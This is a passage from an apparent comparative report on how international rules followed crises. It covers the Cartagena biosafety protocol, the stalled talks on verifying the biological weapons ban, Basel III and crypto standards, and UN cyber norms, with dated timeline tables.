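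Delegates reached this bargain in Montreal on 29 January 2000, eleven months after the collapse. Mayr credits the success largely to the format, now called the Vienna setting after an informal meeting there in September 1999. Each bloc had one spokesperson at the table, and the spokespersons drew coloured balls from a bag to fix the order of speaking. In Montreal they used coloured teddy bears instead. Mayr also thinks the failure in Cartagena helped, since journalists and consumers began to ask why the exporters had blocked a deal. In December 1999 a WTO conference in Seattle also broke down, ending a plan to discuss biotechnology under trade rules. Koester suspects the plan's backers devised it to disrupt the protocol. The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the Miami Group got most of what it wanted on grain, though better procedure and public pressure may well have mattered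 too.

### Advance informed agreement, step by step

The core of the protocol is advance informed agreement, a new name for Malaysia's 1991 idea. This procedure covers living modified organisms intended for release into the importing country's environment, such as seed for planting.

1. Before the first shipment, the exporting country notifies the importing country's authority in writing, or requires the exporter to do so. The notice describes the organism, the modification, the intended use and the existing risk assessment.
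2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days and states whether it will follow the protocol's procedure or its own law, which must be consistent with the protocol.
3. It bases its decision on a scientific risk assessment, and can make the exporter carry this out and pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of receiving the notice it approves the import, refuses it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. Unless it approves without conditions, it must give reasons.
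5. If it misses either deadline, its silence does not count as consent.
6. It can change its decision when new scientific information appears, and the exporter can ask for a review.

Only the first shipment of an organism for a given use requires all this. Most medicines for people, goods in transit and organisms for use in closed facilities are exempt.

The protocol took effect ninety days after the fiftieth ratification, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Status of Ratification and Entry Into Force*. The threshold counted countries regardless of how much they traded, so the protocol could take effect without any member of the Miami Group. Only Uruguay, of the group's six members, has joined since. The United States must ratify the parent convention before it can join. In 2019 the United States, Argentina and Canada together had about 57 per cent of the world's area of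 genetically modified crops.

Their absence limits the procedure less than these figures suggest. An exporter in a country outside the protocol has no duty under it to notify anyone, but an importing country can demand the same information under its own law. An American seed company therefore needs approval from any country that has a working biosafety system. The countries that lose most are those without one, for which the procedure was mainly designed. The convention's parties had set 2010 as the year by which every party to the protocol should have a system, but in 2003 more than a hundred developing countries were still drafting theirs. In 2023 the Convention on Biological Diversity's *20th Anniversary of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* listed an implementation plan and a plan for training officials among the recent achievements. The exemption for grain probably matters more than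 the missing exporters, since it takes most of the trade out of the procedure even between parties.

### Liability, gene drives and synthetic biology

The negotiators in Montreal had also postponed the question of who pays for damage. The parties opened talks on liability at their first meeting, in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004, and aimed to finish in four years. They took more than six and a half, and adopted the Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on 15 October 2010. It needed only forty ratifications but did not enter into force until 5 March 2018. Governments had little reason to hurry because there had been no large accident. Under the protocol, they must either require whoever controls a modified organism to prevent or repair significant damage to biodiversity, or repair the damage themselves and recover the cost. National law still governs compensation for private losses.

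The procedure is harder to apply to gene drives. A gene drive is an engineered sequence that nearly all offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use one against malaria mosquitoes. Mosquitoes cross borders without an exporter or a shipping document, and Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of genetic engineering, argues that gene drives therefore undermine consent. The protocol covers accidental crossings, but it only requires that affected states be warned of a release that could harm them, and gives them no right to refuse it. The parties began discussing gene drives in 2016. In October 2024 they welcomed guidance on assessing the risks, which is described as "voluntary" in the decision from the Convention on Biological Diversity.

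Synthetic biology, a loose term for designing organisms or their parts more extensively than older methods allowed, has produced even less law. An expert group's report under the Convention on Biological Diversity (2026) describes the organisms now in use or early development as similar to those the protocol already covers. If so, states may not need a new treaty for them. In 2024 an expert group's proposal for in-depth assessments of priority topics met strong opposition, according to Third World Network, and governments dropped it, keeping only a plan to share skills and technology. The draft in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026) shows that delegates still disagreed in August 2026 about whether to adopt that plan or only take note of it.

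The conference in Yerevan adopted decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment in October 2026, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The draft decision on risk assessment had offered at most two more pieces of voluntary guidance.

### The biological weapons talks

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspections or organisation to check compliance. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run a secret weapons programme in breach of the convention. The parties had started an expert study of verification in 1991, and in September 1994 they created the Ad Hoc Group to draft a binding protocol.

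By the spring of 2001 the group's chairman had a complete draft of about 200 pages. It would have required countries to declare their relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and face investigation if another party suspected a violation. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons, and that visits would expose secrets of its biodefence programme and its drug companies. Supporters of the draft replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate on the last day of a review conference, and the parties suspended the conference for a year. When it resumed, they agreed only to hold annual meetings.

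The United States objected to both protocols, but only the biosafety protocol could work without it. An importing country can check seed at its own border even if the exporting country hasn't signed the protocol. Verifying a weapons ban requires inspecting the countries that have the laboratories, so the draft weapons protocol would have lost most of its value without the United States, the largest of them. The United States also had a full vote in the Ad Hoc Group, which worked by consensus, but in the biosafety talks it depended on its allies to block a text.

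In December 2022 the parties created another working group to discuss verification, among other subjects. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI-based verification system. The group was still meeting in December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

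### Dates and starting points

The approval of the Flavr Savr is a reasonable shock for the biosafety case, since selling modified food made trade in it likely. It also makes the response look quicker than it was. The parties were already considering a protocol under a clause from 1992, and the tomato may have had no influence on them at all. The alternatives give much longer waits:

| Start date | Years to the mandate | Years to entry into force |
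|---|---|---|
| November 1973: first recombinant DNA in bacteria | 22.0 | 29.8 |
| February 1975: Asilomar | 20.7 | 28.5 |
| November 1991: Malaysia's proposal | 4.0 | 11.8 |
| May 1994: Flavr Savr approval | 1.5 | 9.3 |

An observer in 1975 could have foreseen the international problem but had no sign of when it would arrive. For a forecaster who starts from a scientific breakthrough, the relevant figure is almost thirty years, most of which was the time the technology took to reach the market.

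The EU has implemented the Cartagena Protocol through its regulation on exports, but most large exporters have still not joined the protocol.

| Instrument | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Entry into force | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena Protocol | 18 May 1994 | 17 Nov 1995 | 29 Jan 2000 | 11 Sep 2003 | Nov 2003 in the EU; incomplete elsewhere |
| Liability supplement | 18 May 1994 | Feb 2004 | 15 Oct 2010 | 5 Mar 2018 | Under way |
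| Verification protocol for biological weapons | 1992 | Sep 1994 | None; talks collapsed Jul 2001 | Not yet | Not yet |

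## Financial standards after banking crises and crypto-assets

Bank regulators can agree on international rules without ratification. Officials from central banks and supervisory agencies settle a common standard in a committee, then write it into their own countries' rules. They agreed on new worldwide capital rules 27 months after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. They finished revising those rules in 2017, but as of early December 2026 the United States had still not adopted the revisions.

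### How a committee's standard becomes law

The most important of these bodies is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which meets at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. It has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to its own history. The heads of those institutions, who meet as the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision, approve its major decisions. These decisions "have no legal force", according to the Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026).

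Each member then turns the standard into law in its own way. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies propose a rule under powers that Congress gave them long ago, take public comments and vote. The Bank of England's regulatory arm does much the same. In the European Union, the Commission drafts an EU law based on the standard, which the European Parliament and national governments can amend before they pass it.

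The only penalty for departing from the Basel Committee's standards is the disapproval of other members. Since 2012 the Committee has published which members have adopted each standard, and supervisors from other countries grade each member's rules. In December 2014 they graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was an exemption for derivatives that banks trade with non-financial companies, which the EU still has.

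### From Herstatt to the first capital accord

On 26 June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency trading. Other banks had already paid Herstatt marks that day but did not receive the dollars they were due in New York, where it was still morning. The failure showed that nobody had settled which country's supervisors were responsible for a bank's business abroad, and that banks had no safe way to exchange currencies across time zones.

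The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a forum of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee by the end of 1974. It first met in February 1975, and that year it issued the Concordat, a paper that divided responsibility for foreign branches and subsidiaries between home and host supervisors. Supervisors had therefore agreed on how to divide their responsibilities within eighteen months of the crisis. The risk of paying one side of a currency trade without receiving the other lasted until September 2002, when banks began using CLS, a jointly owned system that releases both payments together.

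Capital standards came later, in response to a different shock. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not repay its foreign debts, and other Latin American countries followed. The big international banks had lent heavily to these countries, and the Basel Committee was already worried that the banks' capital was shrinking relative to their risks. But a country that raised its capital requirement alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage, particularly against Japanese competitors that operated with little capital. In January 1987 American and British regulators announced a joint standard. Other countries then had reason to fear that their banks would have to meet it in New York and London without having had any say in it.

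The Committee published a proposal in December 1987, and the governors approved the Basel Capital Accord, now called Basel I, in July 1988. Banks had to meet its 8 per cent minimum by the end of 1992. In September 1993 the Committee confirmed that the Group of Ten's international banks were doing so.

The accord came 14 years after Herstatt failed and six years after Mexico's announcement. The six-year lag is more useful to a forecaster, because the failure of one currency-trading bank did not indicate that other banks were short of capital.

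### From Lehman Brothers to Basel III

When Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, the international standard for bank capital was Basel II, which the Basel Committee had issued in June 2004 after almost six years of preparation. It let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were. Many of them entered the crisis with too much debt and too little cash.

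In April 2009, six and a half months after the bankruptcy, the leaders of the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies, responded by creating the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It replaced a smaller forum that the G7 had set up in 1999. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks, regulators and bodies such as the Basel Committee. It looks for weak points in the financial system, makes recommendations and monitors whether members carry them out. Under its charter, none of this creates legal obligations.

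In September 2009 the G20 leaders promised new bank capital rules by the end of 2010. Central bank governors and heads of supervision announced the main numbers in September 2010, the G20 endorsed the package in November, and the Basel Committee published Basel III in mid-December.

Like the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions, the regulators could build on earlier work. The Basel Committee published principles on managing cash shortages in the month Lehman failed, and it tightened the rules on trading and complex securities in July 2009. Markets had been in trouble since August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas froze three investment funds. Basel III came three years and four months after that.

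### What changed in the capital rule

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that can absorb losses, so that depositors don't have to. The safest kind is common equity, the money shareholders have put in plus the profits the bank has kept. Regulators compare capital with *risk-weighted* assets, counting risky assets in full and safer ones only in part.

Suppose a bank owns €40 billion of company loans, €120 billion of mortgages and €40 billion of government bonds from rich countries. Under the 1988 weights, the company loans count in full, the mortgages count at half and the bonds count as nothing. The bank has €200 billion of assets but only €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its minimum requirements, in billions of euros, would be:

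| | Before Basel III | Under Basel III |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity, minimum | 2 | 4.5 |
| Common equity, extra buffer | None | 2.5 |
| Total capital, minimum | 8 | 8 |
| Total capital with the buffer | 8 | 10.5 |

Basel III kept the 8 per cent minimum but raised the share that had to be common equity. Under the old rules, a bank could meet most of the requirement with other instruments, including long-term debt that absorbed losses only once the bank had failed. If our bank held the bare minimum under those rules, a €2 billion loss would wipe out its common equity. Under Basel III, it would have €5 billion left after the same loss. It would still meet the minimum but would have used most of its buffer, so it would have to stop paying dividends until it had rebuilt its capital.

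Basel III also made banks exclude doubtful items, such as goodwill, from their equity, so the real increase was larger than the table shows. The largest banks need a further 1 per cent or more, depending on their size and connections. The Committee also added a leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights and requires capital of at least 3 per cent of all assets and similar commitments.

### The 2017 revision

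The Committee still had to deal with banks' own models. Its studies found that banks' calculations of risk-weighted assets varied worryingly, and many investors had stopped trusting the reported ratios. The revision it completed in December 2017 limits how much a bank can gain by using its own models. Under this limit, called the output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5 per cent of the total under the standard method. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and €50 billion under its own models has to use €72.5 billion, which raises its common equity requirement, with the buffer, from €3.5 billion to about €5.1 billion.

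European banks relied heavily on models and held many low-risk mortgages, so they had the most to lose from the floor. Arguments over its height delayed the deal by about a year. The Committee had begun this work in 2011, so the revision took more than six years, compared with 15 months for the 2010 package.

### Slow implementation

The EU, then including the UK, and the United States began applying the 2010 package in January 2014, a year after the agreed start. They have been much slower with the 2017 revision. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the governors moved its agreed start from January 2022 to January 2023.

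According to the Basel Committee, the output floor was in force in about 80 per cent of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, but the new rules on trading risks were in force in only about 40 per cent. The Committee's reviews of whether members' rules match the agreed text will run until 2030.

The EU has applied most of the revision since January 2025, with the output floor rising in steps to its full level in 2030. It has twice postponed the trading rules, most recently to January 2027, because it did not want its banks to face them before American banks did. The UK moved its start date several times and settled on January 2027, with some of the trading rules following a year later. British regulators gave uncertainty about American plans as one reason for the delays.

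The American plans changed repeatedly. The agencies' first proposal, in July 2023, would have raised common equity requirements for the affected banks by 16 per cent, and a 2024 version would have raised them by 9 per cent for the largest banks, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. Banks lobbied hard against the increase. In March 2026 the agencies started again with a version that moved the threshold for the full rules from $100 billion to $700 billion, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Another law firm, Debevoise (2026), says the new version and changes to the annual stress tests would together slightly lower requirements.

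On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, who oversees bank supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the US Basel III proposal by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, Reuters). The proposal gave no calendar date for compliance, and *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) warned that without one, banks' risk departments would struggle to get money to prepare. The final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026). If adopted in December, they would therefore take effect in the middle of 2027, nine and a half years after the Basel Committee agreed the text and almost nineteen years after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

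The problem is wider than one country. In the Financial Stability Board's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), Randal Quarles, who held Bowman's post until 2021, describes "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years". The reforms to derivatives markets, however, are largely complete. Quarles left the causes for a later report, but memories of the crisis have faded, and each delay gives other governments a reason to wait, since none wants its banks alone to carry higher costs. The European and British postponements clearly show this second effect.

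### Crypto-assets

Bitcoin began operating in January 2009, but few regulators noticed. In October 2013 American police shut down Silk Road, an online drug market whose customers paid in bitcoin. The shutdown made it obvious that criminals could move money without going through a bank, while the rules against money laundering depended on banks to identify their customers.

Those rules come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989. Its recommendations are not binding either, but it publishes a list of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with suspicion. The FATF issued guidance on virtual currencies in 2015. In March 2018, after a boom in crypto prices, G20 finance ministers asked it to review its standards. It extended them to crypto businesses that October and adopted the detailed rules on 21 June 2019, 15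 months after the request.

Under the 2019 rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), countries must license or register crypto exchanges and make them check their customers. An exchange must also pass on the names of the sender and the recipient when it transfers crypto-assets for a customer, as banks do with wire transfers. Countries may apply a lighter version of this transfer rule to amounts below 1,000 dollars or euros. The UK began enforcing the transfer rule in September 2023 and the EU in December 2024. By April 2025, the FATF had assessed 138 jurisdictions and rated only 40 of them largely compliant with its crypto standard.

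Two Chicago exchanges started trading bitcoin futures in December 2017, which brought the asset into regulated markets. Two years later, the Basel Committee published a discussion paper on how much capital banks should hold against crypto-assets. It then issued two formal proposals, and its governors endorsed a standard in December 2022. The standard sets a risk weight of 1,250 per cent for most holdings of assets such as bitcoin. With a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, a bank must therefore hold a dollar of capital for every dollar of bitcoin. Banks get much easier terms for stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency, but only if the tokens pass strict tests.

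CMS's *BIS* (2022), a law firm's notice, gave January 2025 as the standard's start date, which the governors later moved to January 2026. Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* (2025) reports that industry groups asked regulators in 2025 to pause and revise the standard. They particularly objected that stablecoins on open blockchains, which anyone can join, do not qualify for the easier terms. That July the United States passed a law on dollar stablecoins that encouraged banks to issue them. In November, six weeks before the standard was due to take effect, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of it.

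In May 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) promised an update on its review later in the year. On 3 December it announced that the review was continuing and that the next update would come in the first quarter of 2027, according to FinWave Japan's *バーゼル銀行監督委員会、銀行の暗号資産エクスポージャー健全性基準のレビュー継続、更新は2027年1〜3月期* (2026). The Committee has not decided to change the standard, but a government that has not yet adopted it now has good reason to wait.

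### Were the rules weak, and the membership too narrow?

Critics think the committees agree quickly because they ask little of their members' banks. In November 2010 a group of finance professors, including Anat Admati of Stanford University, called in the *Financial Times* for banks to fund at least 15 per cent of their total assets with equity. The Basel III leverage ratio is 3 per cent, which lets a bank own assets worth 33 times its capital. Lehman's assets were about 31 times its equity at the end of 2007, although the two measures are not identical. The governors also softened Basel III soon after agreeing it. In January 2013 they let banks count a wider range of assets towards a new requirement to hold enough cash-like assets for a 30-day crisis, and gave them until 2019 to meet it in full.

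Defenders point out that Basel III more than tripled the common equity requirement, counting the buffer. Banks considered the reforms demanding. Their main international lobby, the Institute of International Finance, forecast in June 2010 that the reforms would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3 per cent lower by 2015. Regulators were also writing the rules during a deep recession, when a sudden large increase in capital requirements might have made banks lend less.

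The bank failures of March 2023 provided evidence for both sides of the debate over the standards. Credit Suisse had reported common equity of about 14 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, twice the basic requirement, shortly before depositors fled and the Swiss government arranged its sale. This counts against the idea that a bank with a good capital ratio is safe. At Silicon Valley Bank in California, the weakness lay in the national version of the rules, because the United States had exempted banks of its type from the 30-day cash rule in 2019.

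The timeline does not show that regulators simply gain speed by accepting weaker standards. They agreed the 2010 package quickly, and it brought the largest increase in required equity. They took more than six years on the 2017 revision, which they designed to leave total requirements roughly unchanged, and unlike the 2010 package, it has stalled.

The complaint about membership is strongest for Basel I, because the developing countries it affected had no seat on the Committee. Under the 1988 accord, banks needed no capital against loans to the governments of OECD countries, the rich-country group, but the full amount against most foreign-currency loans to other governments. A loan to a bank outside the OECD counted in full if it ran for more than a year, but at only a fifth if it was shorter. This made short-term lending to developing countries cheaper, and many economists think it added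 to the short-term debt that foreign lenders refused to renew in the Asian crisis of 1997.

It is doubtful that a larger Basel Committee would have taken longer to agree, which is one of the usual defences of its small original membership. The other is that a few countries were home to most international banks. The Committee had members from 13 countries when it spent almost six years on Basel II. In 2009 it admitted China, India, Brazil and eleven other jurisdictions, and the larger Committee agreed Basel III within two years. Two cases don't prove much, and Basel III built on Basel II, but they suggest that the financial crisis affected speed more than the Committee's size did. Membership also doesn't guarantee that a country will apply the standards, and the United States, a member since 1974, has not always fully applied them.

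### Dates for the financial cases

The table has no entry-into-force column because all these standards are non-binding. The mandate for the 1988 accord has no exact date because the Committee's concern about capital grew gradually in the early 1980s.

| Instrument | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordat on supervision | 26 Jun 1974 | End of 1974 | 1975 | Gradual |
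| Basel I | Aug 1982 (26 Jun 1974 if counted from Herstatt) | Early 1980s | Jul 1988 | End of 1992 |
| Financial Stability Board | 15 Sep 2008 | Nov 2008 | 2 Apr 2009 | Apr 2009 |
| Basel III, 2010 package | 15 Sep 2008 | 25 Sep 2009 | 16 Dec 2010 | Jan 2014 in the EU and US; fully phased in by 2019 |
| Basel III, 2017 revision | 15 Sep 2008 | 2011 | 7 Dec 2017 | Jan 2025 in the EU, except trading rules; Jan 2027 planned in the UK; US vote expected Dec 2026 |
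| FATF crypto rules | Oct 2013 | Mar 2018 | 21 Jun 2019 | Sep 2023 in the UK; Dec 2024 in the EU; incomplete elsewhere |
| Basel crypto standard | Dec 2017 | Dec 2019 | 16 Dec 2022 | Due Jan 2026; incomplete and under review |

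## Norms for state behaviour in cyberspace

Governments have discussed cyberattacks at the United Nations since 1998. They have agreed on eleven voluntary norms for their own conduct, but no treaty. Like the Basel standards, the norms have no legal force, but compliance with them is harder to check because they apply to intelligence services and armed forces, which operate in secret.

### How states reached the norms

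In 1998 Russia introduced a draft resolution on information security in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. Russia wanted the UN to consider banning the most dangerous "information weapons", but the text the Assembly adopted mainly asked governments for their views.

Most of the later work took place in Groups of Governmental Experts, small bodies that could issue a report only if every member agreed. From 2019 the Assembly also set up open-ended working groups, which any UN member could join. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026) traces the resolutions behind each body.

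| Body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group, 2004–05 | 15 states | No agreed report |
| Expert group, 2009–10 | 15 states | Report recommending further dialogue |
| Expert group, 2012–13 | 15 states | Report accepting that international law applies to cyberspace |
| Expert group, 2014–15 | 20 states | Report with the eleven norms |
| Expert group, 2016–17 | 25 states | No agreed report |
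| Expert group, 2019–21 | 25 states | Report with guidance on applying each norm |
| Open working group, 2019–21 | All UN members | Report reaffirming the norms |
| Open working group, 2021–25 | All UN members | Report creating a permanent body |

The turning point came in 2009, when the United States under President Obama dropped its opposition to Russia's yearly resolution. It had cast the only vote against the resolution from 2005 to 2008. The experts agreed on their first report in 2010.

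After the talks failed in 2017, the United States backed another expert group and Russia backed an open working group. In December 2018 the General Assembly approved both, the first by 138 votes to 12 and the second by 119 to 46. The UN has 193 members, so at least 64 voted for both. Small delegations then had to follow two sets of meetings on the same subject, and many governments came to want a single forum.

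### What the norms cover

The norms appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The group, which included China, Russia and the United States, met for four separate weeks over eleven months. Three of the norms restrict what a state may do:

- A state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as its power grid or hospitals, or support others who do.
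- A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that break international law.
- A state should not attack another country's computer emergency response teams, who repair systems after an attack, or use its own teams to attack others.

Most of the remaining norms concern protection and cooperation. States should, for instance, secure their own infrastructure, help others whose infrastructure is under attack, and encourage people to report software flaws. They should also weigh all relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker.

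The norms' wording leaves governments a lot of room. The infrastructure norm covers only operations "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government that considers its operation lawful can conclude that the norm does not apply. A government that hosts criminal hackers can deny knowing about them. The norm on computer emergency response teams is the most precise and arguably adds the most to existing law.

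Implementation has been slow even where the subject is uncontroversial. The same experts recommended a directory of officials whom governments could contact during a serious incident, but the UN did not launch it until May 2024, almost nine years later. *From launch to delivery*, published by the Berlin think tank interface, attributes the wider delays to a lack of capacity, continuing disagreements and geopolitical tension.

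### Whether attacks moved the talks

Starting on 27 April 2007, after Estonia's government removed a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers with traffic for about three weeks. Estonia blamed Russia, which denied involvement. This is a reasonable date from which to measure how fast the law adapted, because the attacks disrupted a whole country and states had not agreed how international law applied to them.

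The cyberattacks on Estonia prompted NATO to adopt a cyber defence policy, but their effect at the UN is hard to detect. The General Assembly had already decided in December 2005 that a new expert group would start work in 2009, and it kept to that date. Estonia gained a seat in the group. The change in American policy probably mattered more, though the attacks may have contributed to that change.

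In June 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The expert group finished its report that July, before anyone had worked out the worm's target. The United States was one of the main supporters of the 2015 norm on infrastructure. Its motive was more likely the exposure of its own power grids and banks to similar attacks than Stuxnet itself, though Stuxnet could have influenced the norm.

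In 2017 the two largest cyberattacks came within weeks of the worst breakdown in the UN talks. On 12 May the WannaCry ransomware began locking computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. On 23 June the UN experts failed to agree on a report, after Cuba and others rejected passages on self-defence, countermeasures and the laws of war. Four days later, NotPetya spread from an update to Ukrainian tax software and caused roughly $10 billion in damage. The United States and Britain later attributed WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence.

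Neither attack led the experts to resume talks. If the attributions are right, both operations violated norms that governments had accepted in 2015, which suggests the problem was poor compliance more than a missing rule. Governments that favoured the existing norms could see this as a reason to enforce them, while those that wanted a treaty could see it as proof that voluntary rules fail.

Covid-19 had a more visible effect on the texts than any of these attacks. In 2021 both UN bodies singled out health care as infrastructure that the norms protect, but this only clarified an existing norm.

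It is too early to judge the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026. That July, several UN delegates had already raised concerns that AI was automating the search for software flaws and letting people with fewer resources carry out attacks, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI tools. UN delegates have held no formal session on cyber security since the rise began.

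### A new treaty or existing law

Russia and Iran lead the states that want a binding treaty on state conduct in cyberspace. They argue that existing law has gaps, or that governments cannot apply it to cyberspace without new rules. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from NAIIS, a Russian information security association, calls for gradual movement towards binding obligations that draw on the idea of a UN convention.

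Most states hold that the UN Charter and other existing law already cover cyber operations, and that a new treaty would cause confusion and set back international security, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. In July 2026, the EU's delegate called international law "fit for purpose in this digital age" (United Nations, transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

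Western governments also distrust what Russia means by information security. In 2011, Russia and China proposed a code of conduct under which states would curb online content that undermined other countries' political or social stability. Critics saw this as international approval for censorship.

A treaty would also be very hard to verify. Cyber weapons are software, which a government can easily hide from other countries, unlike a nuclear test in the atmosphere. Identifying an attacker also often takes months. These problems are a strong argument against a ban on cyber weapons, but a weaker one against a treaty that made the existing norms binding, since governments already accuse one another of violating those norms on the same imperfect evidence.

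States have not agreed on how existing law applies to cyberspace, which also weakens the claim that it suffices. They still dispute whether a cyberattack can count as an armed attack that justifies self-defence. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) counts only 37 states that have published a position of their own. The EU's delegate put the total above 100, but that included states covered by the joint positions of the EU and the African Union. Pacific island states are more cautious and asked in July 2026 for help training lawyers first, since they cannot judge whether the law has gaps until they understand how it works.

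The two sides have obstructed each other even on clarifying the law. Many countries wanted the UN's new permanent body to include a group on international law. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, others blocked it because they feared it would lead to a treaty.

### Why there is no twelfth norm

UN experts wrote in 2015 that states could develop more norms over time, and UN bodies have repeated this since. In 2021, however, the UN's open-ended working group put proposals for new norms in a chair's summary because delegations could not agree on them. Digital Watch recorded that during negotiations on the next working group's final report in 2025, France, the United States, Estonia and New Zealand asked to delete passages that emphasised new norms. They wanted states to apply the eleven existing norms, while Russia and its allies wanted more.

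The disagreement over a treaty makes the dispute over new norms harder to settle. A government that considers existing law sufficient has reason to resist new norms, because each addition suggests that the framework is incomplete and could later become the basis of a binding rule. Because decisions require consensus, a few such governments can block a proposal. As a result, in 2025 states weakened the language on new norms and did not adopt a checklist for carrying out the existing ones. The Stimson Center thinks both outcomes were probably part of the same compromise.

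### The permanent Global Mechanism

The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the eleven norms for state behaviour. The group adopted the report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after eleven sessions and four years of talks. The main result was agreement on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly then endorsed.

The Mechanism holds an annual meeting of all members and runs two thematic groups, one on security threats and one on helping countries build their defences. It will hold a review conference every five years. Delegates met in March 2026 to organise the work but could not agree on an agenda for July, partly because Iran and Russia objected to its wording. They also argued over whether the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, could choose the leaders of the thematic groups herself.

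In July they adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and López's choices went ahead, so Australia and Egypt lead the group on threats and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other. Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part. A single government could block an applicant without giving a reason. The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. So far the Mechanism has settled procedure but produced no new norm or shared interpretation of the law.

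EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* points out that permanence spares delegates the fight over what will replace an expiring group, but also removes the deadline that used to force them to agree on a text. The experience of the mercury negotiators, who finished a month before their deadline, suggests that this loss could be serious. A review conference several years away is unlikely to put the same pressure on delegates.

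### Treaties against cybercrime

Governments have gone further in regulating cybercriminals than in regulating their own conduct in cyberspace. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime for signature in November 2001. Parties must criminalise hacking, computer fraud and similar acts, give their police powers to secure electronic evidence, and help with one another's investigations. The convention needed only five ratifications and entered into force in July 2004. About eighty states have joined, including the United States and Japan. Russia refused, objecting to a clause that lets police obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government.

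Russia sought a UN treaty on cybercrime. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60 to start negotiations, with the United States and EU members opposed. They took part anyway, and delegates agreed on the UN Convention against Cybercrime in August 2024. More than seventy states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. It needs forty ratifications to enter into force and was still well short of that number in April 2026.

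This negotiation was easier than one on state conduct because almost every police force wants evidence from abroad, whereas a treaty on cyber operations would restrict the governments negotiating it. The rules of procedure also let two-thirds of the delegations decide if consensus failed, so no single country had a veto.

Kulesza argues that separating crime from state conduct is a mistake, citing the online fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which took an estimated $9.9 billion in 2024. A criminal treaty cannot force cooperation from a state whose officials are involved. In her view, a state that knowingly tolerates the compounds also breaches a customary duty that the 2021 expert report confirmed. The duty's customary status is contested, as the experts listed it among the voluntary norms and Britain has said there is not enough state practice to make it binding.

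### Dates for the cyber cases

The norms came 8.2 years after the attacks on Estonia. After 19.6 years, there is still no binding treaty on state conduct, or even a mandate to negotiate one. Neither figure measures only the response to the attacks, because Russia had raised the subject nine years before them. No single shock prompted the cybercrime treaties, so only their later intervals are useful.

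| Instrument | Shock | Mandate | Agreed text | Entry into force | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven voluntary norms | 27 Apr 2007 | 27 Dec 2013 (Dec 2011 for the first group asked to study norms) | 26 Jun 2015 | Non-binding | Incomplete |
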